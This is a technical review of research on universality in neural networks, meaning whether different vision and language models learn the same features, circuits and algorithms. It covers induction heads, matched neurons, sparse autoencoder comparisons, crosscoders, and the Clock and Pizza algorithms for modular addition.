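Olah and colleagues proposed testing universality by using artificial networks to predict a previously unknown feature, then looking for it in brains. They said that finding it would be "extremely strong evidence" for the hypothesis. Curve detectors wouldn't qualify, since neuroscientists already believed that brains have them. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

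Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found something similar in mice. They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice and recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images. They trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses, then used it to generate 20 images per neuron that differed as much as possible but should each produce at least 85% of the response to the neuron's best image. When they showed these images to the same mice, the neurons' average response was about 75% of the response to the best image, not far below the prediction.

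The images showed that many neurons had a field of view with two parts. One part needed a fixed pattern, while the other responded to almost any patch cut from a particular texture. Ding and colleagues built new images to match this description, and these produced 86% of the response to the original generated images. Images built as if the whole field responded to texture produced only 31%. In about 77% of neurons, the texture part preferred finer detail than the fixed part, which Ding and colleagues write closely parallels the high-low frequency detectors of artificial networks.

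Does this pass the test? I would be too generous to call it more than a partial success.

The suggestion came six years before the finding, but Ding and colleagues did not set out to test it. They drew the parallel afterwards, and nobody had specified how close a resemblance would confirm it. The resemblance is also incomplete, because the coarse side of a mouse neuron's receptive field needs one particular pattern, whereas InceptionV1's detectors take input from a group of units that responds to coarse textures in general.

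Some of the evidence about frequency also comes from the predictive network alone. Ding and colleagues replaced the objects and backgrounds in photographs with striped gratings, then tested the images on simulated mouse neurons but not on real mice. Of the simulated neurons, 99.1% preferred an image containing a boundary, and for 39.2% the two sides of that boundary differed only in frequency. The team also traced connections between real neurons and found that the receiving neurons tolerated more variation than the neurons feeding them. That fits a hierarchy, but it does not show that the mouse builds its detectors from a fine-texture group and a coarse-texture group.

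### Searching for matches automatically

Researchers noticed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors by looking at units, but an automatic search can find shared features that nobody would have thought to look for. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) searched eight vision models, including classifiers, models trained without labels, a model trained to match images with text, and image generators. Generated images were run through the models, and the activations of units in different models were correlated position by position. A pair was kept only if each unit was among the other's closest matches.

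Dravid and colleagues found units for the same common visual concepts in models with quite different training goals. Matching units by where in an image they respond can't separate two features that always occur in the same place, and it doesn't show how each model computes the feature. The researchers also used the matched units to shift and zoom objects in generated images, so the units affect the output, at least in the generators.

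In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) replaced single units with one dictionary of concepts that can reconstruct the activations of several vision models. Thasarathan and colleagues later extended this approach from one layer to many in their work on cross-model circuits. They found that a few hundred shared features are nearly sufficient for recognising a class in both models they compared, which is the most direct evidence so far that large vision models share circuits as well as features.

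The models may still recognise the class in other ways, and training a joint dictionary tends to favour shared entries. Both models also have hundreds of features that only one of them uses in its circuit, which Thasarathan and colleagues attribute to the models weighting the same concepts differently. This looks more like weak universality than strong universality.

### Induction heads

An induction head depends on an earlier head. Take the text "Dr Okafor arrived. Dr", and treat each word as one token.

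1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Okafor" now also holds the information that the token before it was "Dr".
2. At the final "Dr", the induction head looks for a position that follows a "Dr". It finds "Okafor" and copies it, which makes "Okafor" a more probable next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, even pairs that never occurred in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore tested for it with a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's probability of being predicted next.

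"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) examined 34 transformers and found induction heads in the ordinary models of every size from two layers to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Only the one-layer models lacked them, as expected if the mechanism needs two heads in sequence. The heads appeared abruptly, early in training. In the same period the models became much better at in-context learning, meaning that they predicted later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. The gap in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token rose from under 0.15 to roughly 0.4 nats, whatever the model's size.

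Olsson and colleagues wanted to know whether induction heads cause most of this improvement. They graded their own evidence by type of model:

| Models | Main evidence | Case that induction heads do most in-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention heads only | Removing heads; reading the mechanism from the weights | Strong, causal |
| Small, with ordinary units as well | Removing heads | Medium, causal |
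| Large, up to 13 billion parameters | Timing during training | Medium, correlational |

In the small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture. An attention head compares the current position with a vector called a key at each earlier position, and they let each key include part of the previous one:

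new kⱼ = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns. This change gives a head information about the previous token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with the change showed the sudden improvement that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models with it showed the improvement sooner.

For the large models, Olsson and colleagues had no complete set of ablations and at most 15 snapshots of training. They acknowledged that other mechanisms combining several heads might form at the same time as induction heads and account for much of the improvement in in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt found that different heads, called function vector heads, perform tasks that the prompt demonstrates with a few examples, so these heads may be a rival explanation for that kind of in-context learning (cited in Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider,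 2025, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*).

Induction heads could recur in every model even if they do only a small part of the in-context learning, so universality does not depend on settling that dispute. The more serious difficulty is that Olsson and colleagues defined the heads by their behaviour, and heads can produce the same behaviour with different algorithms. They saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position. The induction head then moves that position forward by one to find the token that followed.

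The label also covers heads that do different things on ordinary text. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passed the random-token test also matched words across English, French and German sentences. Another sorted short phrases by type, such as a month with an animal or a colour with a fruit, and gave about 65% of its attention to earlier examples of the right type.

Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, found both similarities and differences in how three public models process repeated sequences. Luick gave each model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy, slightly weakened the vector for one token in the first sequence, and measured the effect at positions in the copy. In Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2-XL, the strongest effect ended up just before the token's second occurrence, where the model has to predict it. But the effect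 built up smoothly across the middle layers of GPT-2-XL, while in Llama it shifted back and forth several times in the early layers. Luick used only random tokens and did not identify the heads responsible.

### When induction heads form

Olsson and colleagues trained each model once, and all models trained on the same dataset saw the examples in the same order. Their results therefore say little about chance differences between runs. Aoyama and colleagues varied the training conditions more systematically, and found that the number of training updates before induction heads appear is approximately

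U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where B is the number of text sequences in each update and C is the length of a sequence in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the sequence length cuts the number of updates by about a third, though the model reads more tokens in total before the heads appear.

Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference to the timing, and the predicted and observed points correlated at 0.986. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of the configurations with two more seeds, and the timing hardly changed. This supports strong universality, because the timing was similar across random seeds as well as model sizes.

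In the same experiments, models never formed induction heads when they were trained on sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, or on text in which too few passages repeated a pair of tokens. In further experiments with artificial text, the formation of induction heads depended most on how often pairs recurred and how reliably the same token followed. Transformers therefore learn induction heads under common conditions, but the architecture does not guarantee that they will. Whether language models without attention heads, such as Mamba, learn a counterpart is a separate question.

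### Whole circuits

An induction head is a small circuit, and larger circuits could recur less exactly. The best-studied larger circuit performs indirect object identification, which means completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found that this circuit, first described in a small GPT-2 model, also appears in a larger one. They then compared it with the circuit that the larger model uses to name the colour of one object in a list.

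The circuits for the colour task and the sentence task shared about 78% of their attention heads. The model was poor at the colour task, but its accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7% when Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to act as they do in the sentence task. This result is relevant to the part of the original hypothesis about tasks, which most comparisons between models ignore. The overlap would be weaker evidence of similarity if many of the shared heads were useful for almost everything the model does, but the rise in accuracy suggests that the two circuits also work in similar ways.

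*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked the circuits for several simple tasks over 300 billion tokens of training, in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Models of different sizes developed the abilities, and the types of attention head behind them, after similar amounts of training. Individual heads sometimes lost their role and others took it over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. A description of a circuit's algorithm may therefore remain correct later in training even if the heads that carry it out have changed.

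Those models all belong to one family, Pythia, and comparisons between families have been less encouraging. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, applied one procedure to Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B on four tasks, including indirect object identification. The procedure selected heads whose attention followed a pattern relevant to the task, then tested whether removing them did more damage than removing randomly chosen comparable heads. It could be used in every model, but it did not identify the same circuit in each. Xu suggests that if this holds for the largest models, each family will need its own analysis.

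Bhardia and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, reached a similar conclusion about how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers. Qwen models consistently relied on a few attention heads to supply the relevant information. In other families, that information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components.

Some differences of this kind may come from how researchers find circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in five Pythia models, the circuit varied with the inputs used to find it. The circuits still worked about as well on a different sample of inputs as on the one used to find them, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02. The connections that recurred across at least three groups of inputs were enough to close more than 99% of the performance gap. If one model can yield several different-looking circuits for the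 same mechanism, finding different heads in two models is weak evidence that their mechanisms differ. Bhardia and colleagues' result is harder to explain this way because their models also differed in how early the information appeared and how widely it was spread.

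## How much of one language model reappears in another?

Gurnee and colleagues measured what fraction of the individual units in small language models recur from one training run to another. They used five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, which other researchers had trained on the same data from different random seeds. The team chose these conditions because they favour universality, so the fraction should be lower for models that differ in more than the seed.

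### Counting matching units

Gurnee and colleagues ran 100 million tokens of text through the models and correlated every unit in the first copy with every unit in the other four. For each unit in the first copy, they kept the highest correlation found in each of the other four.

The highest of many thousands of correlations will usually be above zero even if two networks have nothing in common, so they needed a null baseline. They multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which approximately rotates the layer, and again took the highest correlation. A rotated layer holds the same information as the original, but each of its columns is a random mixture of all the units. The excess correlation of unit i is

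ϱᵢ = (1/4) Σₘ (maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ̄ᵢⱼ)

where m runs over the four other copies, ρᵢⱼ is the correlation of unit i with unit j of copy m, and ρ̄ᵢⱼ is its correlation with column j of the rotated version. The excess is large only if some unit in the other copy is a much better match than random mixtures of units are.

Gurnee and colleagues called a unit universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they acknowledge that there is "no principled threshold". If a unit's best partners have an average correlation of 0.75 and the baseline is 0.2, the excess is 0.55 and the unit counts as universal. A unit with an average of 0.65 and the same baseline would not count, although a correlation that high is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

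By this standard, 1,253 of the 98,304 units in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) were universal, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal units. But Pythia-160M has about as many units as GPT-2 small, so size can't fully explain the differences.

A unit with a good match in one copy usually had a good match in all of them. The highest and lowest of a unit's four correlations differed by an average of only 0.105 among universal units and 0.049 among all units. Weak universality suggests that each network learns a different subset of a common family of units, in which case many units should have a close match in some copies and none in others. These results show little sign of that, although features that involve several units could still follow this pattern.

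### What the universal units do

To find out what these units respond to, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of them by hand and then wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test measured how much of a unit's variation a simple property of the text could explain. Most of the units they could classify belonged to a few families.

| Family | What the units respond to |
|---|---|
| Single-token | One particular word or piece of a word; mostly in the first two layers |
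| Alphabet | A letter on its own and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it; found for 18 of the 26 letters |
| Previous-token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma |
| Position | How far into the text the token is, whatever the token |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms |
| Topic | Places in Canada or Japan, medical abstracts, text that isn't in English |

Many universal units have near-duplicates in the same model, so the 1,253 universal units represent fewer distinct features. In one case, 105 units all responded to the beginning of a text. Very few of the universal units have nearly identical weights, so the near-duplicates may differ on rarer inputs, or the model may combine several noisy detectors of one feature for a more reliable result.

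Gurnee and colleagues also found that almost all universal units in the later layers directly raise or lower the probability of some group of next tokens. One unit, for instance, raises the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, units that raise probabilities become more common after the halfway point, and units that lower them become much more common at the very end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters show largely the same pattern. This similarity doesn't depend on pairing individual units, so a count of matched units doesn't measure it.

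One unit in GPT-2 medium's last layer makes the model less confident without much changing its ranking of the possible next tokens. The unit has large weights, but it hardly favours any token over another because the output it adds to the model's internal vector lies almost entirely in directions that the final prediction step doesn't use. Before that step, however, the model rescales the whole vector to a standard size. When the unit is active, the vector gets longer, so the rescaling shrinks everything else in it and the predicted probabilities become more even. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar unit in GPT-2 small.

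### Why a small share can matter

A count gives every unit the same weight, whatever it contributes. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tested how much the universal units contribute by removing them. They used five copies of GPT-2 small, saved a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training, and 5 million tokens of text. They compared the first copy with each of the others separately instead of averaging over all four. The percentages of universal units were:

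| Point in training | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| Half | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| Three quarters | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

The share of universal units depends far more on the threshold than on the amount of training. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 makes the share almost five times as large, while tripling the training raises it by about a fifth. More than 80% of the units that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and the figure was above 90% in the last two layers.

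When Nandan and colleagues set the output of all universal units to zero, the model's predictions changed substantially. Removing only the first layer's universal units did disproportionate damage. The team also reports that removing all the non-universal units changed the predictions very little. This is hard to believe because, taken literally, it would mean that GPT-2 can work without about 94% of its ordinary units. It would be more convincing to compare the effect of removing the universal units with that of removing equally large random groups of non-universal units from the same layers.

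Universal units plausibly still have a large effect relative to their number. Single-token units are concentrated in the first two layers, and every later layer depends on the output of those layers. Universal units near the model's output act directly on the predictions. Universal units also tend to have large weights. Training penalised large weights in these models, so a unit is unlikely to keep them unless they are useful.

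But what isn't universal may still be important. A model could spread an important feature over hundreds of units, none of which has a close match in another network. Removing any one of those units would do little harm, and the feature would add nothing to the count.

### Transformers and Mamba

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that studying individual units is the wrong way to understand most of what a network does. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) notes that the models may share features that were obscured by polysemantic units, and says that research has not definitively established how universal features are. Several groups have therefore repeated the comparison using the dictionary entries of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of individual units.

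In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer, with a 24-layer Mamba model that has about 130 million parameters. Mamba has no attention heads and instead carries information forward in a running state, a list of numbers that it updates at each token. A separate step, called a local convolution, mixes each token with the few before it. Both models divide text into tokens in the same way, and both were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text.

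Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 entries on the output of each layer in both models. They ran a million tokens through the models and found, for each Pythia entry, the most correlated entry anywhere in Mamba. They repeated the comparison with a second Pythia model trained from another seed, and with a second set of SAEs trained on the first Pythia model.

| What Pythia's SAE entries were compared with | Average correlation with best partner |
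|---|---|
| A second set of SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. Most of the shortfall from a perfect 1 was already there when only the SAEs differed. More than 30% of Pythia's entries had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. When Wang and colleagues compared individual units, they found almost no similarity between the two models. Matching entries tended to be at the same relative depth, so an entry from Pythia's layer 5 usually had its match around Mamba's layer 10.

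The small difference may slightly understate the effect of architecture. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so it has twice as many candidate entries, which makes a high best correlation more likely by chance. Wang and colleagues had no rotated baseline for the SAE entries.

Correlation also varied with the kind of feature. Pairs with a correlation close to 1 mostly responded to single tokens, such as a particular suffix, digit or punctuation mark. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Two entries might respond to the same theme but differ in which examples activate them most, which lowers their correlation. Most entries with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear interpretation. The average is therefore better evidence that the two models share simple features than that they share complex ones.

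Wang and colleagues then looked for an induction circuit in Mamba. They replaced the activations along one path at a time with activations from an altered text, and measured how much the probability of the correct continuation fell. The running state in layer 17 mattered most. Given "Dr Okafor arrived. Dr", a transformer stores the information about the first "Dr" at the position of "Okafor". Mamba's local convolution combines "Dr" and "Okafor" one position later, at "arrived", where the combined information enters the running state. At the second "Dr", the model retrieves "Okafor" from that state.

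Wang and colleagues call this the same algorithm with a delay of one token, and they don't know why the delay occurs. The algorithms closely resemble each other, since both models store each token together with the one before it and look it up later, but the components that carry out these steps are quite different. Wang and colleagues studied one Mamba model and described the similarity between the circuits without measuring it.

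### Comparing the arrangement of features

Two models might also arrange their features in similar ways even if individual features match only loosely. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* by comparing models within the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families. They paired each SAE entry in one model with its most highly correlated entry in the other, then compared the two sets of directions with SVCCA, a version of canonical correlation analysis that first discards directions with little variance. Their tables had one row per pair of entries instead of the usual one row per input, so a high score means that the entries have similar positions relative to one another in both models.

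The score between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings of the same entries. A stricter comparison, which measures whether entries far apart in one model are also far apart in the other, gave only 0.195, compared with almost zero for random pairs. Middle layers were generally the most alike.

These scores describe a selected part of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or other non-concepts, pairs with none of their top five tokens in common, and cases where several entries shared a partner. This usually left about 20% of the pairs, but for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 it left 7%, with a score of 0.3. The result shows that two models of the same family contain a similarly arranged subset of features, but not how large that subset is.

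The researchers also compared groups of features that share a subject. Between two Pythia models, 24 pairs of emotion features had a similarity score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 when the pairs were shuffled. Country-name features in two Gemma models scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 when shuffled, but this difference was not statistically significant.

As a control, Lan and colleagues trained SAEs on a Pythia model with random weights. About 1% of the feature pairs between this model and the trained one survived the filters, and the similarity scores were very low. When they trained SAEs in the same way on normal models, only 2% to 4% of pairs survived, so the contrast in survival is weaker than the 1% figure alone suggests.

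Another of their controls is more troubling for the method. Two SAEs trained from different seeds on the same Pythia-70M model had an average score of 0.376 when compared layer by layer, well below the 0.70 between two different Gemma models. Pythia-70M can't be less similar to itself than one Gemma model is to another. Lan and colleagues attribute the low scores to training these SAEs on only 100 million tokens, whereas the published Pythia SAEs they used elsewhere were trained on about 8 billion.

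### Two dictionaries for one model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) studied this problem by training pairs of SAEs on the same layer of the same model, with the same data in the same order, and changing only the SAE's seed. Both SAEs describe the same activation space, so their directions can be compared without mapping one space onto another. Paulo and Belrose matched entries between the two SAEs twice, once by the directions used to read each feature and once by the directions used to write it. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

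For a layer of Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 entries shared only 30% of their entries. For a layer of Pythia-160M, dictionaries of about 33,000 entries shared 42%. Even with nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

Unshared entries were harder to interpret on average, but many had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be read as a complete list of the features the model uses.

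The overlap also depends on how researchers build the SAE. It fell when Paulo and Belrose used larger dictionaries or let more entries be active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs that limit activity with a penalty overlapped more than "TopK" SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest entries and set the rest to zero. Wang and colleagues used the penalty, which probably explains part of the difference between their average of 0.81 and Paulo and Belrose's 42%. The two numbers also measure different things, since 0.81 is an average correlation and 42% is the share of entries that pass a threshold.

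Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, changed the result even more by adding a slight penalty on large weights when training TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. With the language model unchanged, the share of in-use entries common to different seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, in one setting the penalty also cut the number of entries in use from 16,384 to about 1,700, so the number of shared entries there would have gone from at most about 330 to roughly 600, a much smaller change than the percentages suggest.

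### Unstable entries and stable subspaces

If an SAE entry fails to reappear, the second SAE may have missed something real, or it may have described the same activations with different directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to distinguish these cases. For each entry in one SAE, they estimated

p = (number of other SAEs with an entry whose cosine similarity is at least 0.7) / 95

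An entry counted as stable if p was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. About 52% of the entries were stable and 10% were unstable.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing random groups of stable entries harmed both the reconstruction of GPT-2's activations and its next-token predictions much more than removing groups of unstable entries. The unstable groups were four times as large, to make up for their entries being active less often. Unstable entries mostly responded to surface details of the text. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable entries but only 11% of those of stable ones.

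Although individual unstable entries hardly ever reappeared, together they covered much the same part of the activation space in every SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using artificial activations generated from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but an entry for one of the other 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. Because a plane has only two dimensions, there are many ways to describe activity within it, and each SAE learned a different one.

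The evidence for this explanation is weaker in GPT-2. The unstable entries filled about 60% of the available dimensions, and any two regions that large would overlap considerably by chance. Better evidence comes from a classifier trained to recognise unstable entries in one SAE from their directions alone, which worked almost as well on another SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable entry arises this way.

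When the experiment was repeated on a GPT-2 with random weights, nearly all the stable entries disappeared. Automatic descriptions of the remaining entries could still score highly for accuracy, so an entry that is easy to describe may reflect nothing the model learned.

### What a percentage of shared features can mean

The percentage of SAE entries that match between two models needs to be compared with the percentage that match between two SAEs trained on the same model, using the same type of SAE, dictionary size and matching rule. If two SAEs trained on the same model shared only 42% of their entries, a comparison between two models might also find 42%, even if the models had exactly the same features. Wang and colleagues included a comparison within one model, so their result is easier to interpret than most.

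Dividing one percentage by the other would give only a rough correction. SAEs recover frequent features more reliably than rare ones, and the frequent ones may also be the most likely to recur across models. The researcher also chooses the total number of entries, so "20% of features" has no fixed meaning, unlike "1.3% of units". Weighting each entry by its effect on the model's predictions would help. Given what Gerasimov and colleagues found about stable entries, the weighted share would probably be higher than a plain count.

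### Comparing model families

Besides comparing Llama with Qwen, Jiralerspong and Bricken used a crosscoder to compare OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained further. They usually reserved 5% of the dictionary for entries exclusive to each model. Because they set this percentage themselves, it doesn't measure how much the models differ.

The exclusive entries are more informative. Qwen had an entry that controlled whether it followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and Llama had one for American exceptionalism. GPT-OSS had an entry that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. To check that an entry was exclusive, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map between the two models, used it to translate the entry's direction, and added the result to the other model's activations. The translated direction did not produce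 the same behaviour for any of these entries.

Llama may still have the concept of agreeing with the Chinese government, because the test shows only that no simple linear translation of Qwen's direction has the same effect in Llama. Most entries in the exclusive parts of the dictionary did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs. In five runs with different seeds or different reserved shares, the Communist Party entry appeared every time and the American exceptionalism entry four times. Narrower entries, on subjects such as the status of Taiwan, appeared in two or three runs.

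*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary transformer with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The two models were trained separately from scratch. The crosscoder produced 18,940 entries that counted as shared because their directions had similar lengths in the two models, but for some entries the two directions were exactly opposite. The paper concludes that ordinary crosscoder training overestimates how much two very different models share. The opposite directions don't establish this on their own, because nothing makes separately trained models represent the same feature by the same direction. A better test would add each supposedly shared entry to both models' activations and check whether their behaviour changes in the same way.

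## Do networks trained on the same task find the same algorithm?

When a feature in one language model has no match in another, researchers often can't tell whether the second model really lacks it. Small mathematical tasks remove much of this uncertainty, because researchers can run a network on every possible input and compare its internals with known mathematics. The most studied of these tasks is modular addition, in which a network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and n − 1 and has to give the remainder when a + b is divided by n. A 12-hour clock works this way. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1.

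Networks usually train on only some of the pairs. They memorise these quickly and, often thousands of steps later, begin to answer the remaining pairs correctly. This delayed improvement is called grokking. By then the networks must have learned some general method, but researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether every network learns the same one.

### The Clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for n = 113 and worked out how it adds. Later papers call this method the Clock algorithm because it treats each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so adding 3 to 10 means turning the hand 90 degrees, from 10 to 1.

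1. The network turns each number into the cosine and sine of its angle. Ten o'clock (300 degrees) becomes (0.50, −0.87), and three o'clock (90 degrees) becomes (0, 1).
2. It combines these values into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The result is (0.87, 0.50), which is the point at 30 degrees.
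3. It scores every candidate answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and this point. One o'clock scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7 scores −1.

In general the score is

score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c)), with w = 2πk/n

where the whole number k is the frequency, or how many times the numbers from 0 to n − 1 go around the circle. With k = 1, the right answer in the example leads by only 0.13. Adding the scores from a second circle with k = 5, on which each hour is worth 150 degrees, gives one o'clock a total of 2, while its closest rivals, 3 and 11, get 1. Networks therefore gain from using several frequencies at once.

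The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in its output scores. Removing these frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The results were broadly the same for other moduli and numbers of layers.

### From clocks to groups

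The hours on a clock form a group under addition. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements, an element that changes nothing, and an inverse that undoes each element. Another group, S5, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order matters.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm that works for every finite group. It uses a representation, which is a rule ρ that assigns a square matrix to each element of the group so that multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their combination: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).

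1. The network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. It multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate c, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c and takes the trace, which is the sum of the entries on the diagonal:

score(c) = tr(ρ(ab) ρ(c⁻¹))

If c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, and no other matrix in the representation has a larger trace. The Clock is a special case in which the matrices are two-by-two rotations. The trace is then 2cos(w(a + b − c)), and each frequency w gives a different representation.

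Every finite group has a finite number of irreducible representations, meaning representations that do not split into smaller ones. S5 has six besides the trivial one. The one-dimensional "sign" representation records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. Two others have four dimensions (standard and standard-sign), two have five, and one has six. A network can use any combination of these representations that distinguishes all 120 elements.

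Chughtai and colleagues trained a transformer and a simpler network with one hidden layer on seven groups, using four seeds for each combination of architecture and group. In every combination, the representations that the networks used explained on average at least 93% of the variance in their input and output weights. The evidence for the multiplication step was less direct, since only 8% to 17% of the variance in the hidden units corresponded to ρ(ab). But the main S5 network needed the ρ(ab) part for the standard representation, since removing it raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

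Chughtai and colleagues then trained 50 networks on S5 that differed only in random seed. Most used two representations, usually sign and standard, but some used more, and the selection varied. None used the six-dimensional one. Across the seven groups, transformers used fewer representations than the simpler networks, despite having more parameters. They concluded that all the networks learned circuits from the same family but differed in which ones they learned, which is weak but not strong universality.

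Networks trained on addition with a prime modulus were bound to vary in which frequencies they selected. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero factor, modulo 113, only relabels the task, but it turns frequency 14 into some other frequency. Random starting weights don't favour any labelling, so all 56 frequencies are equally likely and nothing makes two runs select the same ones. Natural tasks rarely have this symmetry, which limits what we can learn about them from this case. No relabelling of S5 exchanges its representations, so the variation between the 50 networks is more informative.

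### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks add without using the Clock or its generalisation, so universality does not always hold even at the level of the algorithm. They used n = 59 and compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention they had fixed to be uniform. The Clock has to multiply values from a by values from b, which learned attention makes possible. With uniform attention, the network only adds or averages the two inputs before its hidden units process them.

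Suppose it averages the points for 10 and 3 on the 12-hour dial. The midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle in the direction of 15 degrees. The pairs 11 and 2 and 5 and 8 also add up to 1 o'clock, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, at 15 and 195 degrees. Each possible answer has a line of its own. The network can therefore add by finding the line closest to the midpoint, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. Doubling the angle turns both 15 and 195 degrees into 30 degrees, the position of 1 o'clock. The resulting score is

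score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.71 for 11 and 2, 0.26 for 10 and 3, and zero for numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so this circle can't distinguish the two pairs even though their sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but errors are still likely for pairs that are nearly opposite. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. The uniform-attention network got 32.8% of the sums right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, and 91.4% when they kept three.

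They left open how the hidden units double the angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that each unit's response is shifted by some angle φ, and that its output weights are shifted by almost exactly 2φ. Adding up many such units approximates an integral, much as thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

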